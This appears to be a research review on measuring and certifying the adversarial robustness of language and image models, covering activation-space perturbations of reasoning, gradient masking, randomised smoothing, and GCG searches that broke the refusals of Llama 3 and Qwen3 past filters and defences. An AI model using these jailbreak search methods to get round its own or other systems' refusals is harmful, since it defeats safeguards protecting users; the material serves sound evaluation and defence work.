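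The results are less reassuring for small models. In Aravindan and Kejriwal's *Fragile Thoughts*, inserting maths errors reduced their accuracy by at least half. Training may explain part of the contrast, because von Recum and colleagues chose models that developers had trained to reason at length. On a test of finding the first mistake in a multistep calculation, QwQ-32B was right 90% of the time, while the older GPT-4, which lacks such training, was right 44% of the time.

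Von Recum and colleagues didn't optimise their edits against the models, so a gradient search might find steps that are harder to recover from. Still, a tester who stops at the first wrong step will overestimate how often a capable reasoning model reaches a wrong answer. These results also provide little evidence about latent reasoning models, which don't write out steps where they could express doubt.

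### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested whether the problems that are easiest to break in activation space are also the ones that fail when reworded. Some papers have measured only one of the two. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) pushes a model's activations along the gradient and uses how they react to estimate whether each answer is correct. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) measures how consistently a model answers different wordings of the same problem.

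Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, come closest to connecting the two. They estimate how far the last-layer activation can move before the next-token probabilities change by more than a set amount. The estimate is

r = τ / ‖J‖

where τ is the tolerated change and J contains the rate at which each probability responds to each number in the activation. They then looked for prompts that gave Llama 3.1 8B both high accuracy and a large r. Compared with prompts chosen to make the right answer more probable, these had almost the same accuracy on unaltered inputs (72% against 70%) but higher worst-case accuracy on altered ones (65% against 40%).

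This is encouraging, but it compares sets of prompts rather than individual problems, and r covers only the final choice of token. In one case, adding the clarification "7 days" to a maths problem cut accuracy from 100% to zero while r rose from 8 to 47. The model had become more stable in a wrong answer, so r indicates fragility only when the original answer is right.

A direct test would start with several hundred problems that one model solves reliably. CODI would be a convenient choice, because gradients pass through its latent reasoning and it solves more than half of GSM8K. The experiment could then go as follows:

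1. For each problem, estimate the length of the smallest breaking perturbation relative to the activation, with the same layers, positions and search budget throughout.
2. Write about 20 rewordings of each problem that keep the correct answer, without looking at the results of step 1.
3. Measure how often the model fails on the rewordings.
4. Check whether problems with shorter breaking perturbations fail more often.

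Hard problems may do badly on both measures, so a simple correlation wouldn't be enough. The analysis should check whether the breaking length still predicts rewording failures among problems with similar margins and numbers of steps. It should also repeat step 1 with random vectors. If those predict the failures equally well, the gradient search isn't needed for this purpose.

The number of problems matters too. A measured correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.38 with 500 problems, but roughly 0.05 to 0.51 with 60, the number of flips per model that Han and colleagues examined in detail.

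The same data could show whether the search finds realistic directions, meaning changes that ordinary text also makes. For each rewording that causes an error, the tester can subtract the original activation at the question's last token from the reworded one and compare the result with δ. If the two point in similar directions more often than expected by chance, the search is finding realistic changes. If they don't, breaking lengths might still help a tester choose which problems to reword, but the vectors would be of little use for explaining how those rewordings cause errors.

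## What does a search that finds nothing show?

The experiment proposed above needs the length of the smallest change that breaks each answer, but for some problems the search will find no such change. From this result alone, the tester cannot tell whether the model withstands every perturbation within the budget or the search missed one that works.

A search that succeeds is much easier to interpret than one that finds nothing. If it finds a perturbation that makes the model answer wrongly, anyone with the model can check it. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that no such perturbation exists, because that would require ruling out every δ up to length ε, and a search tries only a tiny fraction of them.

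### An upper bound on robustness

Any problem that a search breaks is breakable, but the search may not break every breakable problem. So

true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy

Suppose a model solves 73 of 100 problems and a search breaks 32 of those answers. The measured robust accuracy is 41%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 41%.

Further searches can lower this bound if the tester combines their results problem by problem. Suppose a second search also breaks 32 answers, 12 of which the first search had already broken. Each search alone gives a bound of 41%, but together they break 52 answers and lower it to 21%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to such tests, recommends counting a problem as robust only if every search fails on it.

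The inequality is guaranteed only if each break is a real failure by the model. If a judge marks a correct solution as wrong, or an inserted token changes the sum, the measured accuracy can fall below the true accuracy.

Stronger searches have overturned many published claims of robustness. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences for language models. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

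### How much the search matters

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, measured how much individual choices in a search affect the result. They attacked the refusals of Llama 3 8B Instruct, which they had combined with a filter that blocks improbable-looking text. Their search is a version of GCG that tests up to 512 candidate strings per step but chooses the replacement tokens without gradients. They ran it three times on 50 harmful requests. The table gives success rates in percent:

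| Search | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full search, up to 500 steps | 98 | 100 | 100 | 99.3 |
| Full search, 100 steps | 90 | 88 | 86 | 88.0 |
| 100 steps, ignoring the filter | 2 | 0 | 22 | 8.0 |
| 100 steps, tokens not matched to those in use | 16 | 4 | 8 | 9.3 |
| 100 steps, gradients choose the tokens | 42 | 82 | 4 | 42.7 |
| 100 steps, same starting string for every request | 46 | 32 | 30 | 36.0 |

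With 500 steps, only one of the 150 attempts failed to break a refusal, and the search broke that refusal in both other runs. Every refusal therefore broke in at least one run. A tester who stopped at 100 steps would have estimated the refusals' robustness at 12%.

Ignoring the filter would have raised that figure to 92%. A search that ignores the filter optimises its strings against the model alone, so the filter may block them. Mismatched tokens did almost as much harm, since one extra space can change how the tokeniser splits a string. Neither mistake produces an error message, so a tester could easily mistake the result for evidence that the model is robust.

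Selecting tokens by gradient gave very different results from run to run. A tester who saw only the third run would have reported 96% robustness. Chen, Wei and colleagues point out that components such as filters often have no usable gradient, so gradients may be a better guide in models without such components.

For each request, the full search also started from the string it had found for the previous one. Someone testing arithmetic could likewise start from a prefix that made the model fail on another problem.

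In principle, an attacker who has the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can. Chen, Wei and colleagues therefore treat white-box results as a cautious estimate of a model's robustness against outsiders. But the estimate is cautious only if the white-box search is a good one, and in their own gradient experiment, the search that used white-box access more fully did worse.

They also judge refusals by their wording, so a "success" may not be a harmful answer, as with many of Akar's suffixes.

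A small search budget can also distort comparisons between models. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) attacked versions of a retriever, a model that finds relevant texts, that had and hadn't been trained against such attacks. The training seemed to help much more when the search stopped after 128 steps than when it ran for up to 512 steps and tested more candidates.

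### Defences that add randomness

Chen, Wei and colleagues ran their search on three models with seven defences. Four of the defences treat the same prompt the same way every time, and at most 2% of refusals survived with any of them. The other three randomly mask or replace tokens or characters before the model processes the prompt, and 62% to 88% of refusals survived with these.

They believe these figures are too high, because randomness makes it hard to tell whether a new string is better than the last. Suppose a swap lowers the average loss by 0.01, but the loss of the same string varies by about 0.1 from run to run. Measuring the difference with a standard error of 0.005 takes 800 runs of each string, whereas GCG normally runs each candidate once.

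Their argument that the missed breaks exist is less convincing. They note that a 20-token suffix is long enough to hold a request that the model refuse and explain the danger, which could lead a safety detector to pass the whole request as harmless. But a request for a refusal is harmless, so the detector would be right. The true robustness may well be much lower than 62%, but this example doesn't show it. Because of this uncertainty, they also prove a lower bound on robustness.

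Sampling tokens creates the same difficulty for someone testing a model's reasoning. Carlini and colleagues recommend averaging over the random choices and checking that the search succeeds with those choices fixed.

### Gradient masking

Randomness and limited numerical precision can both cause gradient masking, where breaking perturbations exist but the gradients don't lead the search to them. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found the precision problem in image networks for reading votes, which were often so confident that their computed gradients were zero.

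The same could happen in arithmetic. Suppose 95 leads every other token by 110 points. The probability of each wrong token is then at most about 10⁻⁴⁸, which is too small for the usual 32-bit number format, so the computer stores zero. If the tester attacks the probability of 95, the gradient is exactly zero and PGD can't move. The margin is still 110 and has an ordinary gradient, so the tester can avoid the problem by attacking the margin instead. *Busting the Paper Ballot* also overcame the problem with a different loss.

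A tester can look for signs of masking without knowing the cause. Raising ε should never make a model look more robust, because the larger region contains the smaller one. If accuracy rises, the search must have missed something. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports such irregular results in one network. Another sign is that a random or gradient-free search breaks answers the gradient search couldn't. Carlini and colleagues consider it strong evidence of masking when a gradient search does worse than a gradient-free one. Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, propose six measurements that automatically detect failures in the optimisation.

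It also helps to raise ε until every model should fail. *Keep It Real* (2025) did this with image models that compress their inputs as a defence. After 400 steps of PGD, all but one had failed, and the paper attributes that model's apparent robustness to masking. It also concludes that the other models' robustness at small ε is more likely to be real. That inference is weaker, because the gradients could be useless in a flat region around the starting point that the search may escape only when ε is large.

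### Does reinforcement learning hide breaks?

Many reasoning models are trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and receives a reward for correct answers. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers this way. The classifier guessed a label and received a reward of 1 if the label was correct. Half of the guesses were random, to encourage exploration.

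The table compares a small network trained this way with one trained normally on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The figures are accuracy in percent:

| Attack | Normal training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7 | 88.5 |
| PGD, 250 steps | 5.0 | 55.8 |
| APGD, a stronger gradient search | 15.4 | 16.7 |
| Square, a gradient-free search | 11.6 | 12.0 |
| Images altered to fool the normal network | 5.8 | 8.3 |

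The attacks don't all measure the size of a change in the same way, so results are only usefully compared within each row. Reinforcement learning made the network 11 times as accurate under PGD attack but gave almost no benefit under the other attacks.

The last row is the clearest evidence of masking. Adversarial images made for the normal network reduced the other network's accuracy to 8.3%, so perturbations that caused errors existed for most of the images on which PGD had failed.

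Zou, Zhao and colleagues attribute PGD's failure to unstable gradients. In the normal network, consecutive gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. In the other network, the similarity was low and sometimes fell to about −0.2, so steps kept partly reversing earlier ones. Their PGD took 250 steps of length 0.3, which would cover 75 in a straight line. If the directions were unrelated, the search would typically end only 4.7 from its starting point, without ever reaching the limit of 7.

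Adding perturbed images to the training made a more lasting difference. Accuracy under APGD was 36% with both methods combined, compared with 25% for a network trained normally apart from the perturbed images.

If reinforcement learning has the same effect on reasoning models, a PGD search on their activations could miss breaking vectors that exist. This is untested. The classifiers were convolutional, and Zou, Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the effect extends to models with attention, which include nearly all language models. The training also differs, because a language model usually learns to predict a huge amount of text before reinforcement learning begins.

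The closest evidence from language models concerns refusals. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) ran GCG on successive versions of Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model. GCG broke 31% of refusals after the model was trained on example answers, 52% after training on human preferences, and 54% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. For Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning intended to make the model safer raised GCG's success rate from 36% to 67%.

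Reinforcement learning therefore didn't stop GCG in these models. But GCG corrects some of the gradient's errors by running its candidates through the model, and these searches lasted at most ten steps. The training may also have made the models more likely to comply, which would hide any loss of gradient quality.

A more direct test would use two versions of one reasoning model, from before and after reinforcement learning. The tester would search for breaking vectors in the earlier version and add them to the later version at the same layer. If these vectors broke answers that a search of the later version couldn't break, masking would be the likely explanation.

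### What 100 failed restarts prove

Suppose a tester starts a search from 100 random points and never breaks the answer. Let p be the chance that one restart succeeds. If the restarts are independent, all 100 fail with probability

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

This drops below 5% once p exceeds 2.95%, so the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3%. After n failures, the upper limit on p is roughly 3/n.

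This limit applies only to that search on that problem, with the same loss, ε and number of steps. It is not a limit on the chance that a breaking perturbation exists. If one start in a million leads to a break, 1,000 restarts will miss it with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.9%. A 95% chance of finding a break would require about three million restarts.

Even a p well within the tester's limit can matter. If p is 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 restarts all fail. An attacker who runs 300 restarts has a 95% chance that at least one succeeds.

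A fault in the search can also affect every restart. If the tester's program splits the text into the wrong tokens, p may be close to zero however fragile the model is. Mądry and colleagues found that restarts agreed in their image experiments, but such agreement doesn't rule out a fault, because misleading gradients could stop every restart at a similar, poor result.

p is also not the failure rate in ordinary use, because users don't choose questions the way a search chooses its starting points. Random testing is even less effective for failures that are rare in use. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A search that aims for failures can do far better, and if a strong one finds none, that is good evidence against accidental failures too.

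### Predicting what a longer search would find

A tester with many models can't run a long search on all of them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, looked for signs in a short search that a longer one would break many more answers. They tested 42 image models with 10 steps of PGD and again with 200, using five restarts for each step size. The longer searches took 41 GPU hours and the shorter ones about two.

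The short search could be misleading. ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its correct answers after 10 steps but only 8.4% after 200. Another model, DINO ViT-S/16, lost just two percentage points.

Their method compares three reductions in the margin:

- L, the largest reduction that the linear formula predicts within the budget, which is ε times the length of the gradient when ε limits the L2 length;
- D₁, the reduction that a single gradient step achieves;
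- Dₖ, the largest reduction found by a search with k steps.

The "drift" is how much further the longer search gets than the single step, as a fraction of the prediction:

ρₖ = (Dₖ − D₁) / L

The curved margin from the earlier made-up example, m = 2 − 4x + 3x² − 6xy, illustrates this. With ε = 0.5, the linear formula predicts a reduction of 2, but a single step reduces the margin by only 1.25. The best change of length 0.5 reduces it by 1.84, so the drift is (1.84 − 1.25)/2, or about 0.3. Even that change leaves a margin of 0.16, so the answer stays the same.

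High drift means that recalculating the gradient is helping the search, so further steps may help too. Across the 42 models, the typical drift after 10 steps had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the loss of accuracy between 10 and 200 steps. The share of answers that survived the short search did not predict this loss (correlation −0.006). In a separate group of models, the correlation for drift was 0.88.

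Seventeen of the models lost at least 20 percentage points in the longer search. If a tester could run it on only 11 models, choosing those with the highest drift would find 11 of the 17. Choosing by survival rate would find five, about as many as picking at random.

Drift can also indicate which of a single model's answers are more likely to survive a longer search. Huang and colleagues compared images that had similar results in the short search of the model DeiT3. When the single step had worked about as well as predicted and drift was low, 91.7% of answers survived 200 steps, compared with 33.3% when the single step had fallen well short and later steps had made up the difference.

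This method predicts the result of a longer search of the same kind. If masking prevents PGD from making progress, the drift will be low and the model will look safe. Huang and colleagues also exclude images whose gradient is practically zero, which is one form of masking. Someone testing a language model could use drift to decide which problems to search for more steps, but would still need another method to check the problems with low drift.

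### Planting weaknesses

Another way to learn more from a limited search is to plant weaknesses for it to find. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) deliberately mislabelled 1% of an image network's training examples and called these mislabelled examples canaries. They trained the network with Mądry and colleagues' method, which uses perturbed images to make a network more robust. The network learned the wrong label for 67% of the canaries.

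Jung and Szyller then used PGD to look for small pixel changes that would restore the original labels. PGD succeeded for 91% of the canaries that the network had learned. The usual attack, with the same pixel limit, succeeded on only 37% of normal test images. Accuracy on attacked test images was almost the same with and without canaries, so it did not reveal these weak spots.

The canaries are artificial, however. Jung and Szyller chose images that were likely to be near a boundary between labels and trained the network on something false about them. The 91% therefore doesn't show how many normal images PGD had missed. A canary also isn't guaranteed to have a break within the limit, so a failed search on one is still ambiguous.

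Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, remove that ambiguity. For each image, they collect random perturbed versions, some well within the limit ε and at least one exactly at it. They then replace the network's last layer with a new one trained to tell the two groups apart. If the new layer separates them perfectly, the perturbation at the limit is a known break. A search that can't find any break in the modified network is too weak to support claims about the original.

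They applied this to the original tests of 13 published defences, and 11 of those tests failed. In one case, the search found only 4% of the planted breaks. The program had left part of the network in training mode, which changed the network's behaviour during the attack. After they fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the search found every planted break, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

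Two faulty tests still passed. In one, the search worked correctly, but its users had aimed it away from the network's own prediction rather than away from the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. In the other, the planted breaks were so easy to find that random changes found more than 75% of them. Running random changes alongside the search shows when the test is too easy.

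The same construction should work for activation changes when the answer is a single token. The tester would add vectors of different lengths at the chosen layer, record the resulting last-layer activations, and train a new output layer to separate them. This test wouldn't show whether the search works on written reasoning.

The tester could train a copy of the model to make a particular mistake whenever a certain word appears, then check whether the search finds that word. Parekh's models with hidden triggers already provide something similar for latent reasoning.

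### When a failed search is informative

A search that finds nothing is much stronger evidence of robustness if the tester can show that:

- the same search, with the same settings, succeeds on models or examples with known weaknesses;
- doubling the number of steps or restarts breaks no more answers;
- other kinds of search also fail, including at least one that doesn't use gradients;
- the reported budget covers ε, the steps, restarts and candidates, and the total computation.

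These conditions work best together, because a curve can level off when the model is robust or when the search is stuck. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised strings on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and tried them on Qwen3-8B. The success rate rose quickly and then levelled off, reaching only 15% by the tenth step. They suspect that the quality of the strings was part of the reason, and more steps on the small model might not have helped. Jiang and colleagues' search for faulty explanations may also have been stuck when its curve levelled off.

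Trying several methods matters because their results can differ widely. Within ten steps, GCG broke 36% of Qwen3-4B's refusals, while a method in which another language model rewrites the request broke 98%. A tester who used only GCG would have reported 64% robustness. Some rewritten requests may have been milder than the originals, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

Counting steps is a poor way to compare how much computation different methods use, since one step of GCG runs the model on 128 candidates. Ehghaghi and colleagues count arithmetic operations instead. Against Qwen2.5 7B, GCG needed about 400 trillion operations per request to break half of the refusals, while a method that fills in ready-made templates needed 23 trillion.

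Their measure depends partly on the size of the model. GCG needed 20 times as many operations to break the 7B model as to break the 0.5B version, but each run of the larger model takes about 14 times as many operations. Most of the increase therefore comes from running a larger model, and only a small part from the extra searching needed to break it.

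## Can robustness be proved instead of searched for?

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated size changes the result. Where a search gives an upper bound on robustness, certificates give a lower one:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy

The model that solves 73 of 100 problems keeps 41 after a search. If a tester can certify 15 of those 41, the true robust accuracy lies between 15% and 41%. The other 26 problems are undecided. A stronger search might break some of them, and a better proof might certify others.

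A problem counts towards the lower bound only if the certified answer is correct, since a model can also be provably stable in giving a wrong answer. Both bounds must also refer to the same model and the same set of perturbations. If a search finds a perturbation that changes a certified answer when these conditions hold, there is usually a bug in either the search or the verifier.

### Checking every case

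Exact methods always determine whether a breaking perturbation exists. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced one for networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If the tester fixes which units pass on their input and which give zero, the network becomes a linear formula that standard algorithms can check quickly. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of these two states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

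Many combinations don't need to be checked. A network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has two units and so four combinations, but x and −x can't both be positive, so the two units are never active together. Reluplex first allows values that break the ReLU rule, looks for numbers that satisfy the linear equations, and then repairs the units that are wrong. It splits a unit into its two cases only when repairs aren't enough, so it can often avoid checking every combination.

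Katz and colleagues proved properties of prototype neural networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 ReLUs. For example, they proved that a network always outputs "no conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

They also showed that the general problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed breaking input, but no known method decides quickly, for every ReLU network, whether one exists. A polynomial-time method would prove that P = NP.

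This doesn't mean that verification must take exponential time. The exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about a basic logic problem, would have supported that claim. But in October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false (reported on the blog Computational Complexity, 2026). The result doesn't make large networks practical to verify.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter wrote in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that no exact method had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 units, and that even those networks needed special training. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, which are often used for images. Language models are even harder to verify because attention multiplies activations together, so it doesn't split into linear cases.

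Methods that need less computation calculate a range for each unit, layer by layer. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the ranges gives 0 to 2 for the sum. But the true sum never exceeds 1, because at least one of the units always outputs zero. These methods never certify a breakable answer, but they may fail to certify a robust one, and the gap between the calculated and true ranges tends to grow over many layers.

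### A proof from noise

In randomised smoothing, the tester repeatedly adds random noise to the input vector and runs the model. The most common answer is the output of a new, "smoothed" model. Cohen and colleagues proved how far an adversary can shift the input without changing that output, and their proof does not require analysing the network.

Suppose the model answers 95 on 90% of the noisy copies and gives a wrong answer on the rest. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every entry. An adversary adds a vector δ of length t, which moves the centre of the noise. If t is small, the old and new noise distributions overlap almost completely, so the share of correct answers can't change much.

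It changes most if all the wrong answers lie beyond a flat boundary, and δ points straight at that boundary. For 10% of the original noise to fall beyond it, the boundary must be 1.28σ from the centre. After the move, the share of correct answers is

Φ(1.28 − t/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A move of 0.5σ therefore leaves at least 78% of the answers correct. The majority is safe until the centre reaches the boundary, at t = 1.28σ. If the original share is p, the certified radius is

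R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

If p is all the tester knows, no method can certify a larger radius, because a model with a flat boundary could have the same p and fail just beyond R. For a linear model, R is the distance to the boundary. In the earlier example with a margin of 2 and a gradient of length 4, noise with σ = 0.39 leaves the answer correct 90% of the time, so R = 1.28 × 0.39 = 0.5, the length of the smallest change that breaks the answer.

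However, the certificate applies to the smoothed model, which runs the original model many times for each answer. The original model must also work on very noisy inputs. In 4,096 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.39 has a length of about 25, or 50 times the certified radius. An ordinary model may do badly on such inputs, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 was right 67% of the time. For 49% of the photographs, it was provably right under any change of length up to 0.5, which is enough to alter a single pixel value by half its range. With σ = 1, it was provably right under any change of length up to 3 for 12% of the photographs, but its accuracy on unaltered photographs was 44%.

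### Certificates have budgets too

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it from samples. Suppose all n noisy copies give the correct answer. The true p may still be slightly below 1, and with confidence 1 − α the tester can claim only that p is at least α^(1/n). At 99.9% confidence, the largest possible radius is:

| Noisy copies, all correct | Lower limit on p | Certified radius |
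|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |

These limits apply even to a model that never makes a mistake. Going from 1,000 copies to 100,000 takes 100 times as much computation and increases the radius by about half. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet photograph.

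Running out of compute is safer here than in a search. Too few samples make the certified radius smaller than it could be, while too few search steps make a model look more robust than it is. The remaining risk is a 0.1% chance that unusually favorable samples produced a wrong certificate.

### Certificates for text

Text needs a different kind of noise. Chen, Wei and colleagues, whose search broke nearly every refusal in models with non-random defences, also certified safety detectors. These are language models prompted only to classify requests as safe or unsafe. The noise masks each token with probability q, or replaces it with a random one. Another model then tries to restore the text before the detector classifies it. Here p is the share of noisy copies that the detector flags as unsafe.

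The adversary may replace any d tokens. As with Gaussian noise, the proof assumes the worst detector that fits the measured p. Chen, Wei and colleagues find this detector by solving a knapsack problem in which each possible noisy text is an item. An item's weight is the probability of getting that text from the original request, and its value is the probability of getting it from the altered one. The worst detector flags items with a total weight of p and the lowest possible total value. The tester finds these items by taking those with the lowest value per unit of weight first, until their total weight reaches p.

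With masking, the answer is a short formula. The noise hides all d altered positions with probability qᵈ, and the resulting texts are equally likely from either request. If any altered position stays visible, the text shows which request it came from, so a text from the original request has a value of zero. The worst detector flags those texts first. After the attack, it still flags at least this share of the copies:

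p − (1 − qᵈ)

For q = 0.1, d = 2 and p = 0.995, the proof guarantees only that the detector will flag at least 0.5% of the noisy copies.

A detector can use such a small guarantee if it rarely flags harmless text. Chen, Wei and colleagues treat a request as unsafe if the detector flags at least 0.0046% of its noisy copies, or about one in 22,000. They chose this threshold after testing 100,000 noisy copies of each prompt in a harmless set. But they didn't check it on a separate set, so false alarms could be more common in use than in their test.

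With random replacement and q = 0.1, a detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 token changes on 50 harmful requests. With masking at the same rate, even a perfect detector couldn't be certified for more than four changes, because 0.1⁵ is below the threshold. In a comparison of three detectors, raising the threshold to 10% reduced the average radius from about 1.6 to zero.

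A radius much larger than two tokens would be undesirable. The researchers annotated the requests and found that, on average, they could withstand at most 2.12 changes before someone could edit out the harmful meaning. A detector certified far beyond that would flag harmless requests.

The second main result is an average radius of 6.41 for a detector based on Llama 3 8B, in a setting meant to resemble suffix attacks. The defender adds 20 copies of a padding string to the end of the request and applies noise with q = 0.25 to everything after the first ten tokens. The radius counts replacements within that region, so it doesn't cover suffixes of arbitrary length.

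These radii can't be combined with the same study's search results to give a range for the true robustness. The searches measured how often a model's reply contained a refusal, while the certificates apply to a detector's classification of a request.

The certificates also took a lot of computation, with a million noisy copies for each request and about two weeks on eight H800 GPUs for the full set of experiments. The 99% confidence level applies to each request separately, so if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 50 estimates is too high could be about 40%.

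This method doesn't give a useful guarantee for reasoning. In principle, a program that checks the final answer to a maths problem could replace the detector. But a guarantee that one copy in 22,000 will give the correct answer is useless, because the correct answer normally has to win a majority. By the masking formula, guaranteeing 50% after a single changed token requires q to be at least 0.5. If a problem contains four numbers, all four then stay visible in at most about 6% of the copies, so the model can rarely solve it. Chen, Wei and colleagues also consider it difficult in practice to certify whole outputs, including chains of thought, this way.

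### Do longer chains dampen a perturbation?

Another approach is to bound how far a perturbation can spread through a chain of reasoning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, represent the question as one vector x and the state of the reasoning after step k as another, hₖ = f(hₖ₋₁, x). They assume that each step can magnify differences only to a limited extent:

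‖f(h, x) − f(h′, x′)‖ ≤ γ‖h − h′‖ + C‖x − x′‖

The constant γ limits how much of a difference in the previous state carries over, and C limits the effect of a difference in the question. They also assume that γ is below 1. If the question vector changes by δ, their theorem states that the reasoning state after K steps changes by at most

(Aγᴷ + C(1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ)) ‖δ‖

where A is the largest possible ratio between the change after the first step and the change in the question. As K grows, the factor in front of ‖δ‖ approaches C/(1 − γ). Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that longer chains dampen perturbations to the input but can't eliminate them.

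The theorem doesn't imply the dampening. The first step starts from the same blank state for both questions, so the change it produces is at most C‖δ‖, and A can't exceed C. The factor in the bound therefore rises with K. With γ = 0.5 and A = C = 1, it is 1.5 for one step, 1.75 for two and 1.875 for three, approaching 2 as steps are added. Under these assumptions, the effect of a changed question can't grow without limit, but the bound gets looser as the chain gets longer.

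This happens because every step rereads the changed question. A one-off change to the reasoning state does fade if the question stays the same.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also derive a radius for linear self-attention, a simplified form of attention without the softmax. Suppose the final state can move by a distance D before the answer changes. For a very long chain, the question vector can then safely move by

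(1 − γ)D / (η + cH²), where γ = √(η² + 4c²X²H²)

Here X and H are the maximum lengths of the question vector and the reasoning state, η is the share of the layer's input that it passes on directly, and c depends on the training data. With η = 0.5, c = 0.1 and X = H = 1, the radius is 0.77D. Doubling X and H reduces the radius to 0.06D, so longer vectors make this simplified model much more sensitive.

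They tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on competition maths and two sets of multiple-choice questions. The perturbations were 11 to 29 versions of the instructions that accompany each question, taken from prompt-optimisation methods, not from a search for failures. They scored how much a model's answers varied between versions, from 0 if all the answers agreed to 1 if all were different. On the maths problems, Llama 2 7B scored 0.48 and Qwen3 8B 0.10.

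When the models were asked to reason in 1 to 16 steps, disagreement fell as the number of steps rose, then levelled off. Extra steps may therefore make answers more consistent across ordinary prompts. But the published trend pools all the models and datasets, so it may partly reflect stronger models both writing more steps and answering more consistently. The trend also doesn't show how the models would handle perturbations chosen to break them.

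The evidence that γ is below 1 is also weak. Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimated it by treating the bound as an equality and fitting it to their data, which gave values from 0.01 to 0.90. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate was 0.48 on the maths problems and 0.01 on one of the multiple-choice sets. The theorem needs a limit that holds for every question, but a fit to typical questions can't rule out others on which differences grow.

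### Where drift grows instead

Other studies have found perturbations that get stronger along the chain, but under different conditions. Gu and colleagues saw growing drift because they added their vector again at every token. This is compatible with γ below 1, since repeated changes can accumulate towards a limit.

Parekh's latent models, like those attacked with TIDES, had been deliberately trained to fail. There is no reason to expect γ to be below 1 for such models.

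The theorem also leaves out the sudden jump in written reasoning when the model switches from one token to another. An arbitrarily small change can trigger this jump, so no finite γ or C can cover it. The theorem's assumption suits latent reasoning better, but all four models in the experiments reason in writing.

A real model can also look back at all its earlier steps, while the model in the theorem sees only the latest state and the question. Looking back could help it recover from a mistake or lead it to repeat one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Cui and colleagues (2024), in which more coherent chains help with correcting errors but are more vulnerable to noise in the intermediate steps.

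### What a certificate for reasoning would have to cover

Smoothing could certify robustness to activation changes even when the model writes its reasoning freely. Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to any function, including one that writes a whole chain of thought and reads off the final number. A tester could add Gaussian noise to the activation at the question's last token, let the model write a solution, and repeat this 1,000 times. The certificate would then hold for every δ up to length R at that layer and position.

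This would also allow for the many valid ways to solve a problem, because solutions that reach the same number count as the same answer. The bound from Wang, Zhang and colleagues instead measures the distance between reasoning states, so a correct solution in different words can count as a large error.

However, a certificate for the final number would not cover the reasoning steps. To certify those, the tester would need a program that judges whether each chain of reasoning is valid, and the proof would be only as reliable as that program. The certificate would also cover only the majority answer, and a user who asks once might get a different one.

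Robustness to changes in the text is harder to prove, because the number of tokens changed doesn't determine whether a question keeps its meaning. Changing 36+59 to 36+58 replaces one token and alters the correct answer, while a harmless rewording may add, remove and replace a dozen tokens. Chen, Wei and colleagues don't cover insertions or deletions. They point to earlier certificates for text classifiers that allow only synonym substitutions, a restriction closer to what a test of reasoning needs.

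When the list of allowed changes is short, a tester can prove robustness by trying every combination. Suppose a problem mentions two people and two prices. With 20 possible names and two ways of writing each price, there are 20 × 19 × 2 × 2 = 1,520 versions. If the model always picks its most likely token and solves every version, this proves that it is robust to all the listed changes, even when it generates its solutions freely. Adding a third person and a third price raises the number to 54,720, which takes a lot of computation if each solution runs to thousands of tokens.
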